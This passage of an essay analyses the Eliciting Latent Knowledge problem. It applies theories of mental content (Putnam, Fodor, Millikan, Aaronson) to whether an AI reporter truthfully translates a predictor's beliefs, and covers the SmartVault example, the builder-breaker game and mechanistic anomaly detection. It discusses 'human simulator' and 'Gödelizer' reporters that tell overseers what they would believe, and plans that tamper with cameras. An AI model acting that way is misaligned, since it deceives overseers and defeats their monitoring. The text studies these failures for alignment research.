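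| Forecast of a diamond after *a* | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Forecast of a diamond after *b* | 0.279 | 0.279 |

For the other variable, the forecast after *a* is 0.944 × 0.95 + 0.056 × 0.25 = 0.911, and the forecast after *b* is 0.041 × 0.95 + 0.959 × 0.25 = 0.279.

More footage from this camera can't help. The probability of any set of recordings depends only on the two forecasts, so it is the same under both variables, however many recordings the owner has. There are four unknown numbers and only two equations, so any pair of display probabilities fits the forecasts if the higher is at least 0.911 and the lower is at most 0.279.

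The choice affects what the owner hears. Suppose the vault carries out *b* and the camera shows a diamond. The probability of tampering is then about 0.35, while the probability that the other variable is "yes" is about 0.14. If the display probabilities are 0.95 and 0.1 instead, the hidden probabilities have to be 0.954 and 0.211 to keep the forecasts the same. The probability of "yes" then rises to 0.72, so the best guess after *b* is "yes" instead of "no".

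Looking inside the predictor doesn't automatically settle which translation is correct. Suppose one internal value is 0.9 after *a* and 0.1 after *b*. A probe that reads this value directly gets the probability of tampering. A probe that multiplies it by 1.1286 and subtracts 0.0714 gets 0.944 and 0.041. Both sets of numbers are in the network in the same sense.

A second camera helps. Suppose it behaves like the first, and only the hidden variable links the two. After *a*, both cameras show a diamond with probability 0.886 if the variable is tampering, and 0.856 if it is the other candidate. If the hidden variable has only two values, the joint footage for both actions determines all four unknowns. If it can have three or more, the unknowns again outnumber the equations.

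Even with all four numbers fixed, the footage doesn't determine what the variable represents. The first column could equally describe a lock that holds 90 percent of the time after *a* and 10 percent after *b*, with the camera showing a diamond 99 percent of the time when the lock holds and 20 percent when it doesn't. After *a*, a reporter that translates the variable as "someone has tampered with the camera" reports that the diamond has probably gone, while one that translates it as "the lock has held" reports that the diamond is probably safe. The numbers fit both translations equally well.

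### A diamond, or a fake that no human would detect

The lock and the tampering have the same effects on the footage. A similar problem arises when different things have the same effect on an internal state. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called it the disjunction problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains it with a fox:

1. Suppose a mental state means whatever causes it. Dogs cause a certain state, so it means "dog".
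2. One evening a fox in bad light causes the same state. We want to say that the person has mistaken a fox for a dog.
3. But foxes are now among the causes of the state, so by the rule in step 1 it means "dog or fox".
4. There was a dog or a fox, so the person made no mistake, and by the same reasoning nobody ever does.

Suppose the predictor in the vault example has a state that is active when the diamond is on the pedestal, and also when there is a fake that no human would detect. In 1,000 scenes, 940 contain the diamond, 10 contain such a fake and 50 contain neither, so the state is active in 950. It is wrong in 10 of those scenes if it means "diamond", but in none if it means "diamond, or a fake that no human would detect". Anyone who chooses the translation that attributes the fewest errors to the predictor will therefore choose the second.

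A human simulator also tracks roughly this disjunction, since people call a stone a diamond if it is one or if it is a fake they can't detect. So the choice between the translator and the simulator reappears as a choice between two contents for one of the predictor's states.

The problem is less serious if the predictor has other states that respond differently to diamonds and fakes. A second state might be active only for glass, and a reporter could use both. If nothing in the network separates diamonds from perfect fakes, the predictor doesn't know which is on the pedestal, and ARC wouldn't blame the reporter for a wrong answer. The awkward cases are those where some part of the network responds slightly differently to the two, but it is unclear whether that difference is about the stone.

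In Fodor's own solution, what a state means depends on which of its causal links depends on the other. Fakes activate the state only because they look like diamonds. If diamonds stopped activating it, fakes would stop too, but if the network learned to spot fakes, diamonds would still activate it. The dependence runs one way, so the state means "diamond". The *Encyclopedia* reports that this solution fails for things a system can't tell apart. People once used "jade" for both jadeite and nephrite, two minerals they couldn't distinguish. Breaking the link between either mineral and the thought would also break the other link, so by Fodor's condition the thought is about neither. By the same condition, if the network can't distinguish a fake from a diamond, its state is about neither.

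Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa also objected that an electrode could produce a brain state whether or not dogs can produce it. This objection is especially troublesome for neural networks, because developers can write any value into them. Every internal state therefore has a cause that doesn't depend on diamonds.

### Making the labels true cheaply

Putnam's argument has a counterpart in ELK, with the roles reversed. The sentences that must be true are the labels people supply, and the network provides the things the words refer to. Training a reporter then amounts to searching for a dictionary, from words to parts of the network, that makes the labels true. When a linguist translates between two peoples, speakers on both sides can object to a bad translation, but in ELK only the people can object.

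Suppose the developers could guarantee an honest reporter, meaning one that never alters the answer its dictionary gives. The dictionary might still translate the predictor's state for something quite different as "diamond", as long as the labels came out true.

Accidental dictionaries are easy to find in a large network. Suppose the network has 1,000 independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be on or off, and the developers have 20 labelled scenarios. A rule that takes the majority vote of three features has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 labels by luck (1 in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576). But there are 166,167,000 ways to choose three features, so we would expect about 158 such rules to fit. With 30 labels, the expected number is about 0.15. More data removes these accidental dictionaries, and so does a penalty on complicated ones. More data would similarly remove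 some of the features that satisfy a consistency loss by accident.

Neither removes a reporter that builds its dictionary to order:

1. It works out what the human teacher would answer.
2. It constructs an interpretation of the network on which that answer is true.
3. It gives the answer.

The second step can be trivial. If the teacher would say "safe" and some internal value is 0.37, the dictionary can define "safe" as "this value is below 0.4". On another run it can define the word differently. Such a reporter is nicknamed a "Gödelizer" after Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") has an interpretation that makes them all true. The proof shows how to construct one.

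Developers could require a single dictionary for every run, but the reporter can satisfy this requirement too. The predictor computes its forecast from its internal values, so the dictionary can define "The diamond is safe" as "The internal values are ones whose forecast would convince a person that the diamond is safe". This definition stays the same across runs and makes every correct label in the training set true. A reporter that uses it is a human simulator, but it also translates the predictor's states, and its answers are completely honest by its own dictionary.

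The argument adds little to ARC's original worry as a prediction about training, because a Gödelizer has to model the teacher just as a human simulator does. Its importance is conceptual. Answers can too easily be true under some interpretation, so the owner needs answers that are true under the intended one. Logicians have no theory of what makes an interpretation the intended one, but philosophers have proposed several.

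### Natural properties

Putnam expected critics to add a constraint, for example that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it. He answered that this was just more theory, because the word "causes" needs an interpretation too. David Lewis replied that an interpretation has to fit the causes themselves, whatever anybody says about them, so the constraint isn't just another sentence that has to come out true. This seems right, and it matters for ELK because the developers can observe what causes the predictor's states without asking the predictor what it means by "cause".

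Lewis's own constraint was that, other things being equal, the right interpretation assigns the more natural properties. Having a certain electric charge is more natural than being a diamond before noon or glass after noon, because only the first marks a real similarity between things. This constraint excludes the swapped "is on the pedestal", the majority votes and probably the disjunction of diamonds and undetectable fakes.

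The naturalness constraint helps less in choosing between "The lock has held" and "Someone has tampered with the camera", since the two are about equally natural. Many of the owner's concepts are also not very natural by Lewis's standard, which starts from fundamental physics. If the predictor represents the world in terms of fields, the most natural interpretation of its states may be about fields, and the constraint won't determine which combination of fields counts as a robbery.

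Developers would also need a way to train for naturalness. The usual substitute is simplicity, but ARC found that penalizing complexity can still favour the human simulator.

### History and function

Some philosophers hold that an internal state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and misrepresents when it is active and that thing is absent. They explain function by past selection, so a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured ancestors whose hearts pumped it. This account suits neural networks, since training keeps the internal states that reduce the loss.

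One history can support several functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes Fred Dretske's example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the low-oxygen sediment they need. A bar magnet held nearby can lure them up to their death. We could say that the magnets have misrepresented where the safe sediment is, or that they have correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Evolution favoured the magnets for both functions, because the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

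Two of the leading theories of representation disagree about what a frog's visual signal means. A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Ruth Millikan asks what had to be there for the prey-catching system to succeed as it did in the frog's ancestors, and concludes that the signal means "frog food". Karen Neander asks what the visual system evolved to respond to. Since a frog's eyes can't detect nutrition, she concludes that the signal means "something small, dark and moving". So if a frog snaps at an inedible pellet, its signal is mistaken on Millikan's theory but correct on Neander's.

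The philosopher Paul Pietroski sharpened the contrast with imaginary creatures called kimu. They enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill every morning to see it, which happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the state that red causes in them means that the place is free of predators, even if no living kimu could recognize a predator.

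Suppose that one of the predictor's states responds to a red warning light above the vault door. Training preserved the state because thieves usually stay away when the light is on, so tracking the light improves the forecasts. One night a thief ignores the light. On Millikan's theory, the state means "There is no thief" and is false, while on Neander's it means "The light is on" and is true. If the owner asks whether there is a thief in the vault, a reporter that follows Millikan's theory will say no, and one that follows Neander's will have to look for the answer elsewhere in the network.

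Appealing to function helps even less with the undetectable fake. In an earlier theory, Dretske distinguished a learning period from what comes after it. A teacher trains an animal until it responds only to dogs, and a fox that sets off the response later counts as an error. Fodor objected that the same fox would have set it off just before training ended, so the animal had learned "dog or fox" all along. Settling the content by what the teacher meant the animal to learn would make it come from the teacher's mind.

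The training signal for the SmartVault's predictor is even less discriminating, since it depends only on how well the predictor forecasts video. If every real diamond in the training footage had been a perfect fake, the loss would have been the same. The predictor's training history therefore gives no reason to translate an internal state as "diamond" rather than "diamond, or a fake that looks the same on camera".

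These problems remain open. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, a later attempt to solve them, calls the indeterminacy problem one of the main reasons people suspect this kind of theory is doomed. Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, wrote that no existing version of the informational or functional theories is enough to pick out the fine-grained, determinate content we assume mental representations have. It doesn't follow that every such theory leaves the diamond's location open, since the owner's questions are fairly coarse.

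### Structure and intervention

Another test of a translation is whether the parts of the network affect one another as the concepts assigned to them should. Nicholas Shea allows this in his account of representation, in which a system's internal parts can represent through relations to one another that mirror relations in the world.

This would separate the lock from the camera, using the same test that can distinguish the predictor's view from the thief's. The developers set the hidden variable to "yes" and run the forecast again. If "yes" means tampering, the new forecast should show the police finding the diamond in the thief's pack, and if it means the lock held, it shouldn't. Each additional connection like this makes it harder for a wrong translation to fit.

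Intervention also helps in choosing between the two probes. Suppose the developers set the internal value to 0, so that the predictor forecasts a diamond with probability 0.2. The first probe then gives a tampering probability of 0, while the second gives −0.07, which is impossible because probabilities can't be negative. The second translation therefore fails, although its defenders could reply that the value never goes below 0.1 in normal use, and that an artificial setting is poor evidence of what the network normally represents.

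Putnam answered appeals of this kind by arguing that talk of what *would* happen needs interpretation like everything else, so it can't exclude unwanted interpretations. The developers can partly avoid that regress because they can carry out the intervention and watch what the network does, instead of talking about it. Putnam could raise the same objection to the developers' own words, including "diamond", but then the problem would affect every conversation about diamonds, not just ELK.

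A more practical problem is that someone has to know the right pattern of effects. People know what should follow from an ordinary theft, but if a plan corrupts the camera's memory through an effect that no human understands, they don't know which changes to look for. The fit also has to be better than every rival's, but two different things can have the same structure. Without its labels, a simple model of a solar system could be mistaken for one of an atom.

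Developers might instead train the reporter to respect the network's structure. One suggestion is to have the reporter accompany each answer with a change to the predictor's state that would change the answer. But a reporter could search through possible states until it found one that produced the desired answers, without interpreting any of them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of the solutions that ARC received, describes a similar loophole in rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's state. The reporter can use that state as a "random seed", a source of arbitrary numbers, to choose among the situations that a person would consider consistent with the footage. Its answers then depend on the predictor's state but give the owner no information about it.

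### Following a concept from its origin

The last remedy is to watch each concept form. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from earlier ones. An archaeologist could decipher a script more easily with a record of how it developed than with only the final tablets. Researchers could likewise interpret the predictor throughout its training. If they know that the next batch of footage introduces diamonds, they can look for a new feature that responds to them, label it, and track it as the network grows. A reporter could then learn from their interpretations, with access to the network's earlier states as well as its current ones.

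This approach has advantages because the network is simpler at the start of training, when people have the best chance of understanding it, and knowing what the training data contained narrows the possibilities. However, the reporter would copy any systematic mistakes the researchers made, and an abrupt reorganization of the network could break the record.

The origin of a concept may also be as ambiguous as its later use. Putnam, who helped develop the historical account of names, points out that it assumes somebody can already single out the thing to be named, so it doesn't explain how any term first acquires a definite reference. When the new feature appears, the early footage contains diamonds and no perfect fakes, so "diamond" and "diamond, or a fake that no human would detect" fit the footage equally well. The researchers will write down "diamond" because that is the concept they have.

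Even if the first label is right, the feature's meaning may change with further training. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that evolved for flight, but some philosophers count only recent selection when they say what an organ is for, which would make the flippers' function swimming. Similarly, a feature might begin by tracking the diamond and, over millions of training steps, come to track whatever makes the camera show one. Its origin and its recent history would then support different translations. Researchers could see from the training record when the change happened, but they would still need a rule for deciding at what point "diamond" stopped being correct.

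## What indeterminacy does to the worst-case version

ARC wants a training method that works however the predictor turns out. Even if networks without a single correct translation were rare, ARC couldn't treat them as a source of occasional error, as most engineers could.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues search for such a method by playing a game on paper between a builder and a breaker:

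1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works and how the people who label the data think.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the method ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the method might produce instead.
5. The builder can object that the test case is impossible, or that training would produce the good reporter after all. The builder can also ask for more details and look for a contradiction in them.

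The breaker has to find another test case if the objection succeeds, and the builder has to find another method if it fails. The game could end with a method that nobody can defeat on paper, which would then be ready for experiments. It could also end with a test case that defeats every method the builder can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible.

The breaker's test case only has to be logically consistent and physically possible, however unlikely it is. Christiano and colleagues give two main reasons for this strict standard. They fear that a method that works for AI systems about as capable as people could fail soon afterwards, when the systems can outsmart their overseers, with little warning and little time to find another. They also think it may make the research easier, because people can try many methods on paper, against very simple predictors, in the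 time it takes to implement one. Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50 percent.

In step 3, the builder has to say what a good reporter would do. Christiano and colleagues have no general account of this, but they argue they don't need one yet because they can choose test cases where the right behaviour is clear.

Their most precise test case uses John Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes to life, and every other cell is dead. The predictor knows these rules and assigns a probability to each possible history of the grid. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. They think in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. This object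 is really a pattern of five live cells. To say whether it is at a certain place at a certain time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which the pattern appears there and then. The human simulator works out the block counts and infers the objects from them, as a person would.

### When the best model has no diamonds

The Game of Life predictor has no variable for objects, but the states of its cells determine where every object is. Other predictors may not divide up the world in a way that fits human concepts at all. This is called ontology mismatch. A model's ontology is the set of things it represents the world as containing. The builder and the breaker arrive at this problem by trying to improve the labels.

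People can label only what they understand. The builder therefore proposes that AI assistants help people do science until a human operator can carry out and label attacks that no unaided person would have thought of. The breaker replies that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, may be a more efficient way to learn than science. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take far less computation than training one that can also explain why. ARC allows only a little more computation than training an ordinary predictor takes, so the assisted scientists might never catch up with the predictor.

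The builder then proposes that people adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the footage. In a speculative method called imitative generalization, a computer searches through possible changes to the human Bayes net, estimates how well people would forecast after making each change, and keeps the best one. The builder hopes the search would add variables for transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the best model may not include those two variables. People who adopted it could forecast the footage but couldn't label anything else. The search might also keep a variable called "diamond" and change what it stands for, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

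This possibility tests the fourth assumption, that people can put the content of the predictor's states in human terms. The result depends on the kind of mismatch:

- The predictor might think in terms of atoms while people think in terms of solid objects. The positions of the atoms still settle where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues find such cases useful for thinking, but they don't expect them to arise often, and they suspect that the translation would be relatively easy to find.
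- The predictor might use principles more abstract than ours, such as laws about how ideas spread through a society, which never mention individuals. Christiano and colleagues say that one could translate these into predictions about individuals, but the predictions might only be statistical. If the predictor represents a wave of burglaries in the city and nothing about this burglar, its states don't settle whether he has the diamond.
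- The predictor might reason directly from a tangle of correlations, which captures real regularities but isn't organized into objects and their parts. There may then be nothing in it, large or small, that settles where the diamond is.

The fourth assumption holds for the atoms, which are a mild mismatch, but may fail for the tangle, which is a severe one.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless hope that people could recognise a correct translation of even a strange predictor. In their story about aliens who hand over the code of our universe, ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years to discover the rules, but people might learn to read the code in only a few years, because they could run it and compare its parts with the video it produces. Similarly, almost every wrong key to a newspaper cryptogram turns a long message into gibberish, so a key that yields sensible English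 is almost certainly right.

They admit that this hope isn't yet a method. They want to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model the breaker might hand them, and they sketch a way to do it in an appendix. Their hypothesis is that the predictor and the person are reasoning about the same reality, and that the reporter correctly matches the parts of their models. The researchers ask how much more likely the evidence for the reporter would be if this were true than if the reporter were random. Suppose a translation starts with a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, then passes tests that the correct translation would certainly pass but only one random translation in a billion would. The odds are now about 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

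The calculation breaks down if a rival translation passes the same tests, because it then gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the rival too, and both odds can't be correct if the translations contradict each other. The hidden variable discussed earlier fits "someone has tampered with the camera" and "the lock has held" equally well, and either translation might seem right to the person who thought of it first. Very short cryptograms have the same problem, since many different keys turn three letters into an English word.

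The blog post *ELK Thought Dump* notes another handicap. Unlike the philosophers' radical interpreter, the developers don't know the physical facts about the vault, so they can't use them to train a reporter.

### The dilemma

I call a predictor indeterminate if two translations of its states fit equally well but disagree about whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and nothing else determines which is correct. ARC has to decide whether the breaker may use such a predictor as a test case.

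If the breaker may use an indeterminate case, the builder gets stuck at step 3. A reporter that answers "yes" and one that answers "no" are equally faithful to the predictor, so the builder can't say which one the method ought to produce. There is no correct reporter for a training method to find, so the worst-case problem has no solution. The game might still be a good way to do research, but it would have ended with a test case that undermines the intuition that ELK is possible.

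ARC could instead exclude indeterminate predictors, and its rules seem to do so already. The breaker has to argue that the model knows its answer is wrong, and an indeterminate predictor doesn't know either way. A method could then win the game, but its guarantee wouldn't cover the excluded predictors. The owner can still lose the diamond, which is in one definite place even if the predictor's states don't settle where.

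Suppose the planner finds 1,000 plans with good-looking forecasts. In 900 of them the diamond is safe. In 95 a thief takes it and the predictor's states settle that he does. In the other five a thief also takes it, but the predictor's states don't settle this. A perfect reporter leads the judges to reject the 95. A random choice among the remaining 905 would lose the diamond about 0.6 percent of the time, but the planner chooses the plan whose forecast looks best. If tampering makes the footage look slightly better than real protection does, the planner will pick one of the five. ARC would still count the training method as a success, since nobody could show that the reporter gave a wrong answer when the predictor knew better.

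One can defend the exclusion by saying that no reporter can report what the predictor's states don't settle. The owner would be no worse off than with a predictor that is ignorant of the theft. But an ignorant predictor will usually forecast the footage badly, and the dangerous plans are the ones whose footage is forecast correctly. It therefore matters how often a predictor could correctly forecast the footage of a complicated theft when its states don't settle whether there is a theft. The efficiency of modelling a common cause suggests that this would be unusual, at least where many cameras and many plans are involved, but ARC adopted the worst case because it didn't want to depend on what usually happens.

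### Plain questions and border cases

ARC restricts narrow ELK to plain questions. This removes the difficulty with the mild mismatch, since "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" is clear to the owner and the positions of the atoms answer it. With the severe mismatch, the question is just as clear and has a definite answer in the world, but the predictor may not contain one. Restricting the questions can make only the human side of the translation definite.

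Requiring the model to understand the question doesn't help either. A predictor that reasons from a tangle of correlations might meet ARC's condition for understanding by forecasting very well what people say about diamonds, including what they would say in hypothetical cases, and a human simulator needs that same ability.

Christiano and colleagues are also indifferent to border cases. They argue that a good future shouldn't contain many, because if it is ambiguous whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. This argument works when the ambiguity is in the world. If someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years, a predictor that models the world as atoms can describe every replacement, and it doesn't matter much whether the reporter says that this is the same diamond. With the severe mismatch, the event may be an ordinary robbery, in which a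 thief puts the stone in his pack and leaves. The ambiguity is then in how the predictor's states relate to our words, and being indifferent to it means being indifferent to whether the owner hears about the robbery.

A better reply is that indeterminacy is harmless if every acceptable translation gives the same answer about the vault. Quine's rabbit parts are harmless for this reason. For the predictor that thinks in atoms, several definitions of "diamond" might disagree about whether a loose layer of surface atoms belongs to the stone, but all of them would put the stone in the thief's pack when he is 30 kilometres away. Nothing guarantees this agreement with the severe mismatch, where the same state may count as a successful lock under one translation and a successful theft under another.

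Developers could turn this reply into a rule and approve only the plans that are safe under every acceptable translation. Christiano and colleagues recommend a similar practical measure for a different reason. They would train many different reporters and treat an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. They add that this would stop working if training rewarded any of the reporters for raising alarms, or for being different for its own sake. The rule has almost no downside with the mild mismatch. With the severe one, some acceptable translations might report a theft for nearly every plan, and the rule would then block nearly everything the vault could do.

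### Penalties for bad reporters

Even when a correct translation exists, training has to find it. The direct translator and the human simulator do equally well on the training data, so Christiano and colleagues try adding a penalty to the reporter's loss, based on some other feature that they hope will count against the simulator. These penalties favour the right reporter only if there is a definite direct translator to compare with the simulator.

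The simplest strategy is to penalise complexity in the reporter. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary specifying how each human concept appears in the predictor. But the human model has a fixed size, and the dictionary grows with the predictor. In the Game of Life, the entry for a ten-million-cell object has to specify the whole pattern, while people's description of how the object behaves needn't grow nearly as much. So if the predictor is large enough, the human simulator is the simpler reporter. If the predictor is also indeterminate, there are several dictionaries, and the penalty favours the shortest whether or not there is any other reason to prefer it.

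Penalizing computation time favors the translator only if the predictor has already worked out the answer. The translator can then look it up, while the simulator has to infer what a person would conclude. Looking up an answer could be slow in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, but the translator may keep some advantage because it reuses the predictor's inference. The breaker's counterexample requires the inferences in the training questions to be fairly easy for the simulator, and Christiano and colleagues find this more hopeful than the earlier counterexamples. However, if the predictor is a tangle of correlations, there may be no answer to look up, and a reporter would have to derive one.

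Another penalty applies to reporters that depend on variables the predictor computes late, such as the forecast video, which it computes last. In the example of the robber whose fake screen later rips, the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether people will see a clue.

The breaker defeats this penalty with a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if he can do it undetected. After the tampering, nobody will believe he has taken the diamond, though it is still uncertain whether he will. A bad reporter can answer "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so, so it will sometimes finish before the direct translator. The penalty also assumes that the predictor determines at some point in its computation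 that a theft occurs. If its variables determine whether a theft occurs only in combination with the final forecast, or never do, an honest reporter has no early point to read.

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator might detect the diamond by checking whether the 38th variable equals the 187th, so it would produce gibberish with a different predictor. The human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. This penalty does the most against indeterminacy, because it also counts against a reporter that can invent a dictionary for any network it is given.

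A bad reporter can avoid a penalty on reporters that work with many predictors by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and answering nonsense if it isn't. The check adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe, even if the predictor is huge, like a model that applies a few physical laws to a vast number of atoms. The penalty also can't distinguish between two ways of interpreting a predictor's variables that depend equally on its details. For example, reading a variable as "the lock has held" takes as much specific information about the network as reading it as "someone has tampered with the camera".

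The last penalty is for inconsistency across scenarios. Suppose some plans have a feature X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. The predictor gives tampering a 49 percent chance after X, because it understands how X can corrupt the camera. People can see X but don't understand it, so they give tampering a 1 percent chance. Both give the vault a 1 percent chance of stopping the thief. After X, the diamond looks safe in about half of the predictor's forecasts. The two reporters explain this differently:

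| Reported after X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | about 25% |
| Diamond really safe | 1% | about 25% |
| Relation between the two | Independent | Almost never together |

The simulator splits the safe-looking forecasts evenly between tampering and safety because people consider the two explanations equally likely and, once they have one, don't need the other. But if tampering and safety were independent and each happened a quarter of the time, they would coincide about 6 percent of the time, so we can recognize the simulator because its answers never include both.

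A more sophisticated simulator could adjust its answers to hide the pattern. Choosing the right adjustments requires identifying where people's expectations go wrong, but a model only twice the size of the human one might be enough for that. If the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human model, the simulator could run this intermediate model many times and still finish well before a direct translator.

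The penalty assumes that honest answers are consistent with one another, which is reasonable if they all come from a single model of the world. But if the predictor uses different models in different situations, an honest report may be inconsistent, and the penalty will then train the reporter to hide a real disagreement between those models.

Predictors of this kind came up again when the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals in early 2022. One proposal was to train reporters for a sequence of ever more powerful predictors, in the hope that a reporter that starts out honest needs only small changes to stay honest. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second model of the world, such as one based on whole objects alongside one based on cells, and averages their forecasts. According to ARC, the direct translator for such a predictor basically consists of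 two direct translators, one for each model. This is a sensible answer as long as the models agree about the diamond. If one model places it on the pedestal and the other places it in the thief's pack, there are two honest answers and no rule for choosing between them.

Another proposal was to require the reporter's answers to change gradually when the world does. Suppose a thief attempts a robbery ten times, putting up a false screen faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then abruptly reports that all is well, while the direct translator's answers barely change. ARC replies that a predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" changes the state only slightly but greatly changes what it describes. An honest reporter would then have to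 change its answers abruptly too.

### When a translation does the inferring itself

The very large predictor defeats the complexity penalty by making the honest dictionary enormous. A complicated enough dictionary might also compute the answer instead of reading it from the predictor, which raises the question of whether it is still honest. Christiano and colleagues say that the worst cases for ELK are those where identifying a human concept inside the predictor takes more complexity than the predictor itself has, and that a reporter can then easily "make up" the structure people are looking for.

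Scott Aaronson discusses a puzzle from Stalnaker in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson suggests that much of what we call knowledge is having a method for answering a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Suppose the predictor has stored the number 1,591, and the reporter announces that its prime factors are 37 and 43. The answer follows from what the predictor stored, but the reporter did the factoring.

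The waterfall argument, versions of which come from Putnam and the philosopher John Searle, takes this to an extreme:

1. Choose some number of possible starting states of a waterfall, say three. The laws of physics take each of them to a different final state.
2. Choose any rule that rearranges the numbers 1 to 3, such as one that turns 1 into 3, 2 into 1, and 3 into 2.
3. Label the starting states 1, 2 and 3. Label the final state that comes from state 1 with a 3, the one that comes from state 2 with a 1, and the one that comes from state 3 with a 2.
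4. Read through these labels, the waterfall has computed the rule.

With enough states, the rule could represent a program that plays chess. Searle concluded that what a physical process computes is always relative to an observer. If so, the predictor's states mean whatever the reporter's dictionary assigns to them, and a human simulator's dictionary is as good as any other.

Chalmers parodied the argument with a proof that a cake recipe, being mere syntax, can never produce something crumbly. Aaronson objects that using a waterfall to play chess would require an efficient procedure for turning a chess position into a starting state of the water, and another for turning the final state into a move. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedures would solve the chess problem by themselves. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults the waterfall, there is an equally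 good one that doesn't, and that needs about as much time and memory. The conjecture assumes a reasonable way of writing down the states of the water, since a strange enough encoding could have the chess moves built into it. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) endorses the conjecture and adds that the claimed equivalence between waterfalls and chess means little unless someone can establish it using a form of computation too weak to solve either problem on its own.

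To test a reporter that reads the predictor's internal values, we can use the same idea and ask whether an equally accurate reporter with similar resources could work from only the plan, the footage and the forecast video. The human simulator could be replaced this way, because it uses nothing else. So could a reporter that works out what the teacher would say and then invents a dictionary to match. In the Game of Life, the direct translator couldn't, because without the predictor's probabilities it would have to infer the history of the cells from the block counts again.

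Under this test, a long dictionary does not count against a reporter. Suppose it takes 10¹⁵ steps to infer from the footage what happened to the diamond, and 10¹² steps for a reporter that can read the predictor's internal values. The reporter avoids 99.9 percent of the work, so it is plausibly translating, even if its dictionary is longer than the predictor's own description. If it needs 9 × 10¹⁴ steps, it avoids only a tenth of the work and does most of the inferring itself. There is no sharp boundary between translating and inferring.

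The test doesn't resolve every kind of indeterminacy. A reporter that interprets a variable as tampering saves as much computation as one that interprets it as a working lock, because both use the same variable. Comparing how much computation translations require can rule out those invented from scratch, but it can't decide between two that both require little.

The predictor may also have beliefs that a reporter doesn't have enough computation to discover. On the interpretationist view, even a predictor that is a tangle of correlations might believe that the diamond is gone, because its forecasts for plans that go on to include a jeweller's inspection or a police search fit no other interpretation. A reporter could request thousands of these forecasts and interpret them. This reporter would pass Aaronson's test, since it depends heavily on the predictor. But ARC requires the finished system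 to run about as fast as the original, so there isn't time for thousands of extra forecasts per question.

ARC could build the test into the game by requiring the breaker to show that some reporter could get the right answer from the predictor with much less computation than it would need starting from the footage. ARC would then have a clear basis for excluding awkward predictors, without depending on intuitions about what a system "really knew". But an excluded predictor could still forecast footage that looks fine when the diamond has been stolen, and the owner would need nearly as much computation to find out about the theft as to work it out from the footage.

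## Versions of the problem that do not ask what the predictor believes

Predictors with indeterminate beliefs are a problem for ELK because it asks for a faithful report of something inside the predictor. The owner mainly wants a warning when the forecast looks good despite a theft, and several researchers have tried to provide one without settling what the predictor believes.

### The same forecast for another reason

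Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) proposes comparing explanations of the predictor's forecasts instead of asking for a report of what the predictor believes. The developers collect cases in which the predictor forecasts that the camera will show the diamond and the diamond does stay in the vault. They look for an explanation of the forecast in those cases. When a new plan leads to the same forecast, they check whether the same explanation covers it, and they reject the plan if it doesn't.

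The explanation has to start from the network's weights and its inputs, and derive the forecast from them. There is a lot to explain, because the forecast contains millions of pixels, the views from different cameras fit together, and the stone looks the same from one moment to the next. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays where it is. This explanation fails for each of the following thefts:

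- A robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light the same way.
- A robber feeds the cameras a false picture, so they no longer pick up light from the pedestal.
- A robber leaves a replica that is exact down to the position of each atom. Normally the atoms stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to put everything back.

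Christiano suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and have it still appear on camera for the normal reason. If it did still appear for that reason after some action, he thinks one could plausibly define that action as not stealing.

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside a model rather than unusual inputs. One of Christiano's toy problems uses the Game of Life. Two sensors each watch a single cell, and in all the training examples a live cell appears at the second sensor exactly 200 steps after one appears at the first, because a single glider (a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally) has travelled between them. In a new example, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing. The readings follow the training pattern, but the computation that predicts them should differ.

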